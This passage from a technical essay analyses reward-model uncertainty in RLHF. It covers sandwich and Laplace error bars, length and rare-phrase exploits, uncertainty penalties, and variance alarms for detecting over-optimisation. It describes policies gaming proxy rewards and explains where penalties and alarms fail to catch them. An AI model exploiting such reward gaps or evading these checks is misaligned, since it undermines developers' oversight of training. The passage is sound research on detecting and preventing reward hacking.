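J = ½ × 0.2007 + ½ × 4 × 0.1789 = 0.458.

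The factor of 4 is the squared length difference in the second kind of pair. The plain formula gives a standard error for θ of 1/√(10,000 × 0.430) = 0.0152. The sandwich formula gives √(0.458/10,000)/0.430 = 0.0157, which is about 3% larger.

The direction of that change depends on which pairs are most informative. Hounyo (2026) proves in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* that, for linear regression, the ratio of robust to classical variance is a weighted average of relative noise levels, with the most weight on the observations most informative about the quantity of interest. A similar calculation applies here. The length-1 pairs supply 26% of the curvature, and their labels vary 0.90 times as much as the model assumes. The length-2 pairs supply the other 74%, and their labels vary 1.12 times as much. The weighted average is 1.06, and its square root, 1.03, gives the 3% change.

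The table follows the policy as it writes longer answers. The error is the proxy reward minus the true utility.

| Length | True utility | Proxy reward | Sandwich standard error | Reward ÷ standard error | Error ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.695 | 0.0157 | 44 | −19 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.390 | 0.0315 | 44 | 6 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 2.779 | 0.0629 | 44 | 60 |

Between lengths 2 and 4 the proxy reward doubles while true utility falls by 2.2. At length 4 the proxy is wrong by 3.78, about 60 standard errors. Neither covariance includes this approximation error, because H and J are averages over pairs with lengths 0, 1 and 2. If true utility at length 4 were 3 instead of −1, H and J would not change.

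The checks from the previous section detect a fault. With 10,000 comparisons, White's statistic would be around 125, against a critical value of 3.84. The expected calibration error is 0.048, which is low enough to pass many practical standards. But both checks use only lengths 0, 1 and 2, so they can show that a straight line fits badly but not whether people prefer longer or shorter answers beyond length 2.

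A developer might correct the reward for length, but the same gap in the data limits any test of the correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves that no score computed on a fixed audit set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers true reward. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited answer. In the paper's experiment, a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened a model's answers as intended, but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

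Real reward models do rely on length, but the relationship is not linear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model that agreed with people on 81% of pairs when they preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. Its reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A neural reward model can therefore learn a curved relationship that the model θ × length cannot, if the training comparisons include answers long enough to show it.

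### A ratio that never changes

The fifth column of the table is constant because length multiplies both the reward and its standard error:

(θ × length)/(standard error of θ × length) = θ/(standard error of θ) = 44.

The same is true of any linear reward head. If a policy doubles every feature difference between its answer and the reference answer, it doubles both the reward and the error bar. The error bar widens as the policy moves away from the training data, as the argument for using it requires, but the reward grows just as fast. A score that subtracts two standard errors still rises by 0.663 per paragraph, compared with 0.695 without the subtraction. The ratio of reward to standard error would fall to 2 only if the developer had fitted the model to about 20 comparisons.

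Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for a common family of networks that are linear within each region of their input space. When an input moves ever further from the data in a fixed direction, an ordinary classifier's predicted probability approaches 100%. With a normal distribution over the weights, or over the last layer alone, the standard deviation grows along with the score and the probability levels off below 100%. They approximate the averaged probability as

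σ(r/√(1 + πs²/8)),

where r is the score and s its standard deviation.

Confidence levels off below 100% by an amount that depends on the covariance, which shrinks as data accumulate. In the length example the limit is σ(70), which differs from 100% by less than one part in 10³⁰. At length 4, the averaging lowers the predicted preference for the long answer from 94.2% by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while the true figure is 27%. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but warn that it also lowers confidence near the data. Here the 10,000 comparisons determine θ so closely that widening the prior would have almost no effect.

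Language models usually rescale their internal features before the last layer, so a policy can't increase the features of a real reward model without limit. The ratio stays constant only while the policy pushes further in one direction, so it can change if the policy alters the mix of features.

### A rare phrase with mixed labels

Reward signals can also favour particular words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. The account does not involve error bars, so it resembles the worked example only in the exploit.

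Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 comparisons set an answer containing a certain phrase against an otherwise identical answer without it, and annotators pick the answer with the phrase 13 times. The reward model adds θ for each use of the phrase. With a flat prior, θ = log(13/7) = 0.619, and the two sums that determine the error bars are

A = 20 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 4.55,

B = 13 × 0.35² + 7 × 0.65² = 4.55.

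They are equal because the fitted probability matches the observed 65%, so both standard errors are 1/√4.55 = 0.469. A policy that uses the phrase five times gets a reward of 3.10 with a standard error of 2.34. The two-standard-error lower bound is −1.59, so by either method the high score may be worthless.

The warning is reasonable, because if annotators were indifferent to the phrase, 13 or more of the 20 labels would still be favourable about 13% of the time. But the warning comes from having so few labels, not from using the phrase five times. The ratio of reward to standard error is 1.32 however many times the phrase is used, so the lower bound is negative for a single use as well.

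More comparisons of the same kind would therefore remove the warning. With the same 65% split, the ratio reaches 2 at about 46 comparisons. With more, the lower bound is positive and rises with each repetition of the phrase, even though no annotator has seen an answer that repeats it.

### A rare phrase with unanimous labels

Now suppose that annotators pick the answer with the phrase in all 20 comparisons. With a flat prior, the loss then has no minimum, as can happen with noise-free gold labels. *Regression and Other Stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020) describes the same problem in a regression on votes in the 1964 US election. The software printed a finite coefficient and standard error, but both depended only on how long the fitting procedure ran.

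Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how this can mislead a policy. Their example has three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, its fitted reward is infinitely higher than the first answer's, and the policy chooses it. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by gradually replacing the recorded labels with the model's probabilities during training.

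A prior also keeps the estimate finite. With a prior mean of 0 and a precision of 0.91, the fitted value solves

20 × [1 − σ(θ)] = 0.91 × θ,

which gives θ = 2.20 and a predicted preference of 90%. Then

A = 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.91 = 2.71,

B = 20 × 0.1² = 0.20.

The standard error is 1/√2.71 = 0.607 by the plain formula and √0.20/2.71 = 0.165 by the sandwich. At five uses the reward is 11.0, with a lower bound of 4.9 by the plain formula and 9.3 by the sandwich. The sandwich gives less uncertainty even though it is based on 20 labels and no observation of repeated use.

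Small residuals cause most of the narrowing. A model that predicts 90% expects an average squared gap of 0.09 between label and prediction, but every observed gap is 0.1, so the average squared gap is only 0.01. The rest of the narrowing comes from leaving the prior out of B. If B equalled its expected value of 1.8, the sandwich standard error would be 0.495. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also replaces B with its expected value, for Bradley-Terry rankings, but does so to save computation.

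If annotators always favoured the phrase, 0.165 would be the standard deviation of the fitted θ across batches of 10,000 comparisons. Another batch might contain 16 or 24 comparisons with the phrase instead of 20, and θ would change accordingly. Rivals cautions that, under misspecification, the sandwich is consistent only if the inputs are drawn at random rather than chosen by a designer. In the length example, fixing the number of each kind of pair at 5,000 would lower the true standard error by less than half a percent. Here, fixing the number of phrase comparisons at 20 would remove all the variation that the sandwich measures.

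But 20 unanimous labels are still consistent with up to 14% of annotators preferring the answer without the phrase. Under the model's predicted 90% agreement, all 20 labels would agree 12% of the time. The plain Laplace formula allows for unseen disagreement because it calculates the curvature from that predicted 90%. Integrating the posterior numerically gives a standard deviation of 0.62, close to the plain Laplace value of 0.607.

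Small changes to the example show how fragile the sandwich estimate is.

| Favourable labels | Prior precision | Reward per use | Plain standard error | Sandwich standard error | Lower bounds at five uses (plain, sandwich) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0.91 | 2.20 | 0.607 | 0.165 | 4.9, 9.3 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.91 | 1.86 | 0.556 | 0.323 | 3.7, 6.1 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.10 | 3.91 | 1.438 | 0.181 | 5.2, 17.8 |

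One dissenting label nearly doubles the sandwich standard error, while the plain one falls slightly. Weakening the prior raises the reward per use from 2.20 to 3.91, so the prior largely determines the size of the reward. It also more than doubles the plain standard error, but the sandwich one hardly changes. With a prior precision of 0.91 and 13 favourable labels, both lower bounds at five uses are still negative, so the prior does not explain the difference between this case and the one with mixed labels.

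Robust standard errors have a similar weakness in linear regression. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports simulations comparing 100 untreated units with a few treated ones, with no real difference between the groups. A nominal 5% test with robust standard errors found a difference 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% of the time with five. The regression fits a single treated unit exactly, so its residual is zero.

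Allowing for uncertainty in J can improve coverage. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* reports a simulation with 10 observations and a flat prior on the coefficients. Treating the estimated J as exact gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true slope 65% of the time. Giving J its own prior raised this to 87% and made the intervals almost twice as wide.

The usual small-sample corrections barely change the standard error for the unanimous phrase. Adjusting each residual for the comparison's influence on its own fit raises it from 0.165 to 0.168, and predicting each label from a model fitted without that comparison gives 0.171. These corrections address overfitting, but the residuals here are small because all the labels agree. Adding the prior precision to B, which is the fix for directions without comparisons, raises the standard error to 0.389.

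*Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019) offers a wider alternative, since bagging with resamples of the original size adds the plain and sandwich variances. The bagged standard error is 0.63 here, and it can never be smaller than the plain one. Even so, the bagged lower bound is 4.7 at five uses and rises with each further use.

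## Penalising uncertain rewards during optimisation

Once each reward has an error bar, a developer can subtract a multiple of it from the reward before optimising, so that an answer with an uncertain reward needs a higher score to be preferred. Several studies have found that such penalties raise gold reward. The penalties may work because the error bars are wide on the answers that the proxy overrates, or because almost any restraint on the policy helps, and these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

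### Lower bounds and variance penalties

The two usual forms are

- lower bound: r − k·s
- variance penalty: r − k·s²

where r is the fitted reward, s is its standard deviation and k sets the strength of the penalty.

The lower bound and the variance penalty differ most when a policy moves far in one direction. With a linear reward head, r and s grow in proportion, so the lower bound keeps rising with distance, or keeps falling if k is large enough. The variance penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually exceeds any gain in reward. In the example of the rare phrase with mixed labels, each use adds 0.62 to the reward and 0.47 to the standard deviation. With k = 1, the lower bound is 0.15 for one use and 0.75 for five. The variance-penalised reward is 0.40 for one use, 0.36 for two and −2.4 for five.

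The variance penalty restrains optimisation less with more data. In the citation example, the variance-penalised reward peaks at about ten sources with 100 one-source comparisons and at about 1,000 sources with 10,000 comparisons, although people value only the first source in either case.

In the lower bound, k is a number of standard deviations, and k = 1.64 gives the fifth percentile of one answer's reward. Selecting among many answers requires a larger k. If 12,500 equally good answers had independent, normal errors, the highest-scoring one would be overrated by about 3.9 standard deviations on average. In the variance penalty, k also depends on the scale of the rewards, so the same k can subtract different amounts under the two methods. If s is 0.2, k = 10 subtracts 2.0 in the lower bound but only 0.4 in the variance penalty.

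Researchers usually try several values of k and compare the gold rewards. A developer who has annotators instead of a gold model would need fresh judgements of the optimised answers to tune k this way. Tuning also hides errors in the overall scale of the standard deviations, because halving every standard deviation and doubling k leaves the lower bound unchanged. Success with a tuned k is evidence that the standard deviations are larger for the answers that need a larger penalty, but not that any of them is the right size.

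Some methods scale the uncertainty penalty using the policy's own answers. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) adjusts the penalty by the mean uncertainty of all answers seen so far, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) computes uncertainty relative to a window of recent answers. Because these baselines change with the policy, they may hide a gradual rise in uncertainty that affects every answer.

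### Deriving the penalty from the KL term

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value of k from τ, the strength of the KL penalty (which they write as β). When the reward is known, the policy that maximises average reward minus τ times the KL divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

They ask what single number should replace r(y) when the reward is uncertain, with a normal posterior of mean μ and variance σ².

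Averaging the exponential over the posterior gives

τ log E[exp(r/τ)] = μ + σ²/(2τ),

which favours uncertain answers. To get a penalty, Hahami and colleagues introduce an imaginary adversary who may replace the posterior p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, at a cost of τ × KL(Q ‖ p). For a normal posterior, the adversary's best choice is the same distribution shifted down by some amount δ. The shift lowers the average reward by δ and costs τδ²/(2σ²), so the adversary minimises

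μ − δ + τδ²/(2σ²).

The minimum is at δ = σ²/τ, and the result is

μ − σ²/(2τ).

This is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2τ). The variance is subtracted only because of the adversary. A developer who maximises the posterior mean reward minus the same KL penalty should use μ and ignore the variance.

The result also depends on the adversary's penalty having the same coefficient as the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set the two coefficients equal for simplicity and note that they could differ. The adversary changes each answer's reward separately, although the same fitted parameters determine all the rewards.

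The result also depends on assuming that the rewards are normally distributed. Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer a reward of 2 and two give it −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With τ = 0.2, the normal formula gives −2.2, which is lower than any member's score. The adversary's exact solution for those ten scores is −0.68. This exact solution approaches the ensemble's mean as τ grows and the lowest score as τ shrinks, so it connects several rules that researchers had proposed separately.

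A Laplace posterior with a linearised network gives each reward a normal distribution by construction. It also avoids estimating the variance from a few ensemble members, an estimate that has a relative error of about 71% with five members. But the formula requires σ² to reflect the true uncertainty. In the length example with τ = 0.01, the penalty at length 4 is 0.20, while the proxy overrates the answer by 3.78. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown whether k = 1/(2τ) works better than a tuned value.

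### Penalties in best-of-n

Yang and colleagues ran the closest test of a Laplace penalty, using the test bed from Thomas Coste and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated two answers to each training prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, fitted to human preferences, picked one. A 70-million-parameter proxy was trained on these choices using rank-8 adapters. Yang and colleagues then computed a plain Laplace posterior over the adapter weights and used the linearised network to get a variance for each reward.

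The policy generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 validation prompts. These answers also give results for every smaller n, because a short formula gives the probability that each answer would score highest in a random subset of n. At n = 12,500 the optimisation pressure is 8.4 nats.

Without a penalty, the proxy reward rose throughout, but gold reward began to fall at very large n. Yang and colleagues tried both penalties with k = 1, 3, 5 and 10 and found considerable gains in gold reward, with the penalty growing stronger at high KL divergence. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at lower divergence. Values of k up to 30 harmed results with the lower-bound penalty more than with the variance penalty, but this could be because the variance penalty was weaker at the same k. The paper reports gold rewards as normalised curves without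 a table of final scores, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other work.

The slight advantage of the variance penalty may also come from which variance was used. Yang and colleagues used the variance of each answer's own reward, not the variance of its difference from a reference answer's reward. Suppose all answers to a prompt share an error of variance 1, and two of them have further errors, independent of the shared one, of variance 0.04 and 0.36. The shared error should not affect the choice between these two answers, but it reduces the gap between their standard deviations from 0.40 to 0.15, while the gap between their variances stays at 0.32.

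A July 2024 version of the paper adds a comparison with ensembles, in which the Laplace penalty did better than an ensemble and a Laplace posterior for each ensemble member did better still. Yang and colleagues also write in that version's conclusion that the method achieves the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty, but no version shows this result. The only reinforcement learning plot shows a policy over-optimising a learned proxy without an uncertainty penalty, and the appendix lists settings for supervised fine-tuning and the reward model but none for a penalised reinforcement learning run. Their evidence for the Laplace penalty is therefore limited to best-of-n.

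The proxy in this test is misspecified only relative to another language model. The gold model gives each answer one score, so its preferences cannot be circular or vary between annotators. If both models wrongly reward the same feature, such as confident detail, answers that exploit this error count as improvements.

Coste and colleagues had earlier tested ensembles of five proxy reward models. They trained all five on the same 46,000 prompts and varied only the random seed, which set the reward head's initial weights and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus k times the variance. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

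With proxies of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised final gold reward over single proxies by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. All three rules achieved gains of this order, including the mean, which ignores the spread between members, so much of the gain came from averaging away the errors of individual proxies. Using the spread made a visible difference with noisy labels, where selection by the mean over-optimised but selection by the other two rules did not. A Laplace penalty does not change the fitted reward, so the gain that Yang and colleagues found over an unpenalised proxy must come from the variances.

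Best-of-n also rules out the explanation that the penalty helps only by keeping the policy closer to where it started. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n depends on n and not on the score used for selection, so penalised and unpenalised selection at the same n move about equally far from the starting policy. The penalty may still favour answers that are typical in some other way, such as shorter ones. Replacing s with the answer's length or its improbability under the starting policy would be a useful control, but neither study reports one.

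### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy can learn to write answers that the starting policy would almost never produce. Coste and colleagues trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with τ = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single proxy and 25% label noise, eliminating over-optimisation required τ = 0.2, which reduced gold reward.

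The formula k = 1/(2τ) gives k = 50 for τ = 0.01. Coste and colleagues found that k = 0.5 worked best among the values they tried in best-of-n, although many others also worked well. The two settings are not directly comparable, but a hundredfold difference suggests the formula's value is a poor default for a small ensemble.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid ensembles by using only the reward model's last layer. Let e be the last-layer features of an answer, and let e_w and e_l be those of the winner and loser of a training comparison. Their uncertainty is

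b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = Σ(e_w e_wᵀ + e_l e_lᵀ) + λI.

The standard deviation from a linear-head Laplace posterior is

√(eᵀA⁻¹e), where A = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ + λI and z = e_w − e_l.

The two have the same form, with b in place of k. But M leaves out the weights p(1 − p) and counts the two answers separately. The sum e_w e_wᵀ + e_l e_lᵀ equals half of zzᵀ plus half of (e_w + e_l)(e_w + e_l)ᵀ. The second term lowers the estimated uncertainty about a feature's coefficient even if both answers always share that feature. After 1,000 pairs in which both answers have a feature equal to 1, with λ = 1, the Laplace standard deviation for its coefficient is still 1, while the formula with M gives 0.022 before multiplication by b.

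Zhang and colleagues prove that this uncertainty, plus a constant, bounds the gap between the fitted and true rewards with high probability. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network is infinitely wide, which makes the true reward nearly linear in the features. They drop the constant because it is the same for every answer. The proof therefore leaves out approximation error that varies between answers.

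Their method, AdvPO, uses this uncertainty to penalise the whole policy at once. Let g be the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference answers, and φ̂ the fitted last-layer weights. Apart from the KL term, the policy maximises

gᵀφ̂ − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

This is a lower bound on the policy's average advantage over the references. The bound is never more pessimistic than penalising each answer separately, because uncertainties in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Zhang and colleagues chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for a value that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts.

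The first test of the method used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies and policies. With τ = 0, ordinary PPO over-optimised on both dialogue and summarisation, while AdvPO kept gold reward high and stayed close to the starting policy. Uncertainty also rose as the proxy and gold rewards diverged under PPO. This is weaker evidence than a link between uncertainty and error among answers from the same stage of training, because uncertainty and the gap between the rewards both tend to grow with training time.

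The next test used proxies trained on human preferences, with a KL penalty of τ = 0.05 during optimisation. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers in both orders, and three people settled the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the first method named, and the rest are ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue, 200 prompts | Summaries, 100 prompts |
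|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty against PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO against per-answer penalty | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |

The first row best isolates the effect of the uncertainty penalty. The lead there is 6.5 points on dialogue, only slightly larger than the standard error of 5.5 points, and 20 points on summaries, with a standard error of about 9. AdvPO's 57-point lead on summaries shrinks to 16 when PPO also uses the reference answers, so the references account for much of it. Zhang and colleagues also picked the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward but avoided AdvPO checkpoints with steadily rising uncertainty, which may have favoured AdvPO.

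*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different error bar for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and standardises each answer's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the paper's example, a padded answer mistakenly given a reward of 20 raises the mean of a group of four to 9. The padded answer gets a standardised score of +1.66, while a good answer with a reward of 8 gets −0.15.

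Their reward model predicts quantiles of the rating that an answer would receive. A conformal procedure then uses held-out ratings to choose how many neighbouring quantile intervals to merge, so that the result contains at least 90% of new ratings. GRPO would give less weight to answers with wide intervals, multiplying each standardised score by

signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance of the answer).

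The signal variance is the variance of rewards in the group minus the average noise variance. Pan and colleagues compute the noise variance by dividing the full width of the 90% interval by 1.64 and squaring the result. A normal 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so their noise variance is four times too large, which makes the penalty stronger.

Unlike a Laplace posterior, these intervals include the spread of ratings among similar answers, which more data do not remove. Their average coverage holds even if the reward model is misspecified, but only if new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Optimisation changes the distribution of new answers.

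Pan and colleagues tested how well the model predicts ratings on the half of the test answers with the least uncertainty. Their method explained a larger share of the variance than the best earlier method on three data sets (0.543 against 0.527, 0.794 against 0.770, and 0.985 against 0.955). Either better predictions or better error bars can raise this score. They mention reduced reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments include no policy training, and they leave broader tests of online RLHF to future work.

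### Searching for another reward that fits

Curvature describes only reward models close to the fitted one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead search for a different reward model that still fits the comparisons but gives optimised answers a low score. Starting from an ordinary proxy, their method, called PET, adjusts the reward model to minimise

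(average reward of its own best-of-n answers − average reward of reference answers) + c × loss on the comparisons.

A larger c keeps the reward model closer to the data and allows less pessimism. The developer then optimises a policy against the fine-tuned reward model in the usual way.

For small changes to a linear head and a fixed policy, this search reduces to a familiar penalty. If g is the average feature difference between the policy's answers and the references, and the loss is a sum over comparisons with curvature A, the lowest value of gᵀθ + c × loss is, apart from a constant,

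gᵀθ̂ − gᵀA⁻¹g/(2c).

This is a variance penalty with the plain Laplace covariance and k = 1/(2c). With larger changes, the search can reach reward models that the curvature at the fitted parameters does not describe.

The reward model must still be able to represent the right alternative. In the length example, every reward of the form θ × length that fits the data well has θ close to 0.695, so a pessimistic search changes little. A more flexible model could fit lengths 0, 1 and 2 equally well and give length 4 a low reward. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward belongs to the class of models searched, their method's policy performs nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover.

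They tested PET on summarisation with 1-billion-parameter models. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged how often the policy's summary beat a human-written one. With best-of-64, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The gain was 9.8 percentage points with best-of-16 and 2.6 with best-of-128. The next table gives the results with PPO.

| Reward | With KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) | Without KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) |
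|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary proxy collapsed, while the one trained on the PET reward did well at a divergence of 114, so staying close to the starting policy cannot explain its success. But an ordinary proxy with a KL penalty performed almost as well, at 40.2%, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without improving much on it. The gain was larger on a film-review task where the judge also supplied the training labels. There, PET scored 98.3 and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8.

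### Whether a successful penalty detects anything

A penalty can prevent over-optimisation even if the error bars it uses contain no information about the proxy's errors. In the length example with k = 700, the variance-penalised rewards at lengths 1, 2 and 4 are 0.52, 0.70 and 0.01, so the policy chooses length 2, which has the highest true utility. But the standard deviation at length 4 would be the same even if people loved long answers. The penalty works here because s² grows with the square of length and because someone who knew the true utility chose k.

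Results from Gao and colleagues provide a baseline for testing whether an uncertainty penalty steers the policy away from overrated answers or only restrains it. In their reinforcement learning experiments, gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. An uncertainty penalty that only restrains the policy should therefore give a point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, while one that steers it away from overrated answers should give a point above the curve.

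| Study | Optimisation | Comparison with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Best-of-n | None, but equal n gives about equal KL divergence |
| Coste and colleagues | Best-of-n and PPO | Several values of τ in PPO, compared at equal τ |
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO | τ = 0 with the gold model; τ = 0.05 with human data |
| Xu and colleagues | Best-of-n and PPO | PPO with and without a KL penalty, at unequal divergences |
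| Pan and colleagues | None | None |

Coste and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison in reinforcement learning. At every τ they tried, the conservative ensembles matched or beat the average single proxy in final gold reward. But policies trained with the same τ can still diverge by different amounts, because the uncertainty penalty also slows divergence. Coste and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both plot gold reward against KL divergence, but they report gains for final policies. A stricter test would tune the KL penalty until the policies trained with and without the uncertainty penalty reached the same divergence, then compare their gold rewards.

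The best-of-n results of Yang and colleagues are therefore the strongest evidence that Laplace variances carry information about a proxy's errors. But that information could be only about estimation error. If some rewards are noisier than others, best-of-n tends to select answers with noisy rewards, and penalising those rewards raises gold reward even if the proxy has no approximation error. Large approximation errors are also less likely in best-of-n than under reinforcement learning, because every answer comes from a policy like the one that generated the training answers.

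### What the sandwich would change

None of these studies used a sandwich covariance. If the sandwich correction multiplied every variance by the same factor, tuning k would cancel the change. The correction matters when k is fixed in advance, as with 1/(2τ), or when the ratio of sandwich to plain variance differs between answers.

That ratio depends on the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of them, so the gold model's preferred answer was labelled the winner 75% of the time, and the proxy was overconfident on any pair where it gave one answer more than a 75% chance of winning. The sandwich would shift the penalty towards answers whose scores depend on such pairs. Zhang and colleagues sampled gold labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities and then mislabelled 30% of pairs at random, so no answer had more than a 70% chance of being labelled the winner. Training pairs where their proxy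 gave one answer more than 70% would shift the penalty in a similar way.

Using the sandwich variance could be harmful when labels are noise-free. In the example with 20 unanimous labels for a rare phrase, the penalised reward with k = 1 peaks at about three uses under the plain variance and at about 40 under the sandwich variance. The sandwich would weaken the penalty on features that always won in training, which are the features a policy gains most by exploiting. Adding the prior precision to the middle matrix, as described earlier, moves the peak back to about seven uses.

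The substitution is easiest in AdvPO, where a developer would compute the last-layer sandwich covariance once before training and use it in place of M⁻¹. An ensemble has no covariance matrix to replace, but training each member on a bootstrap resample would add the sampling variation that different random seeds leave out. Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the data because members trained on less of it were worse. In PET, the plain curvature comes from the loss itself, so a sandwich version would require a different measure of fit.

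A direct test could reuse the design of Yang and colleagues, keeping their 12.5 million answers and gold scores and recomputing only the variances. Researchers could tune k separately for each covariance on some of the prompts and compare gold rewards on the rest. They should expect no difference in a case like the length example, where the sandwich variance is about 6% larger than the plain one at every length, so both penalties select the same answers after tuning.

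## Using reward variance as an alarm

An alarm uses the same error bars as a penalty but does not change the training objective. The developer watches the variance of the policy's rewards and steps in when it rises too far. This avoids penalising good answers during training, but the developer must choose a threshold and decide what to do when the variance exceeds it.

### Setting the threshold

Before training, the developer has the starting policy answer each of a set of held-out prompts several times. One answer to each prompt serves as the reference. For every other answer, the developer computes √(gᵀCg), the standard deviation of the difference between its reward and the reference's. The threshold is a high percentile of these values, such as the 99th. At regular checkpoints, the policy answers the same prompts again, and the developer records the share of answers whose standard deviation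 is above the threshold, which starts at about 1% if the 99th percentile is used.

Counting the answers whose reward standard deviation exceeds a threshold can reveal an exploit that is hard to see in the standard deviation of the average reward. In the example of the rare phrase with mixed labels, using the phrase five times gives a standard deviation of 2.34. If 5% of the policy's answers do this and the threshold is below 2.34, the share of answers above the threshold rises from 1% to about 6%, while the phrase contributes a standard deviation of only 0.12 to the policy's average reward.

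As with a tuned penalty, multiplying every variance by the same factor doesn't change when the alarm fires, because the threshold scales with them. The plain and sandwich alarms are therefore identical when the reward model has a single parameter, but they can differ when it has several features. Suppose one reward model has both features from the worked example: length, with 10,000 comparisons, and a phrase, with 20 unanimous comparisons. The starting policy writes up to two extra paragraphs and almost never uses the phrase, so the threshold is the reward's standard deviation at two extra paragraphs.

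| Answer, compared with a minimal one | Plain Laplace | Sandwich | Sandwich with prior added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra paragraphs (the threshold) | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Four extra paragraphs | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| One use of the rare phrase | 0.607 | 0.165 | 0.389 |
| One use of a phrase absent from all comparisons | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

All three versions flag four paragraphs and the rare phrase. The unadjusted sandwich would never flag the phrase that appears in no comparison, so an alarm should use the version with the prior.

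When the alarm fires, the developer can stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint or strengthen the KL penalty. But high variance does not show that the flagged answers are bad, so it is often better to first ask annotators to compare them with the starting policy's answers. One hundred comparisons estimate the win rate to within about 10 percentage points, and they can also be added to the reward model's training data, which has too few comparisons of answers like these.

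### Absolute variance or variance relative to the gain

A developer could instead compare each answer's standard deviation with its gain in reward and count the answers whose gain is less than two standard deviations. This relative alarm ignores unfamiliar features that did not raise the reward, such as a new way of formatting lists. It fires for the rare phrase with mixed labels, where the gain is 1.32 standard deviations.

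The relative alarm misses an exploit of a well-measured feature such as length, because the gain stays at 44 standard deviations however long the answer is. The absolute alarm does fire at four paragraphs, where the standard deviation is twice the threshold.

A relative alarm tests whether there are enough comparisons to support the gain, assuming the model has the right form. An absolute alarm tests whether the answers have moved away from those in the comparisons. Approximation error can grow large for such answers, so an absolute alarm is more likely to detect over-optimisation, but it also raises more false alarms.

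### False alarms over many checks

Repeated checks make a false alarm much more likely. Suppose each check uses 500 fresh answers, of which about five exceed the threshold if the policy has not changed. An alarm that fires at ten such answers gives a false alarm in 3% of checks, but about 96% of runs with 100 independent checks have at least one. If the alarm fires at 15 answers instead, about 2% of runs do.

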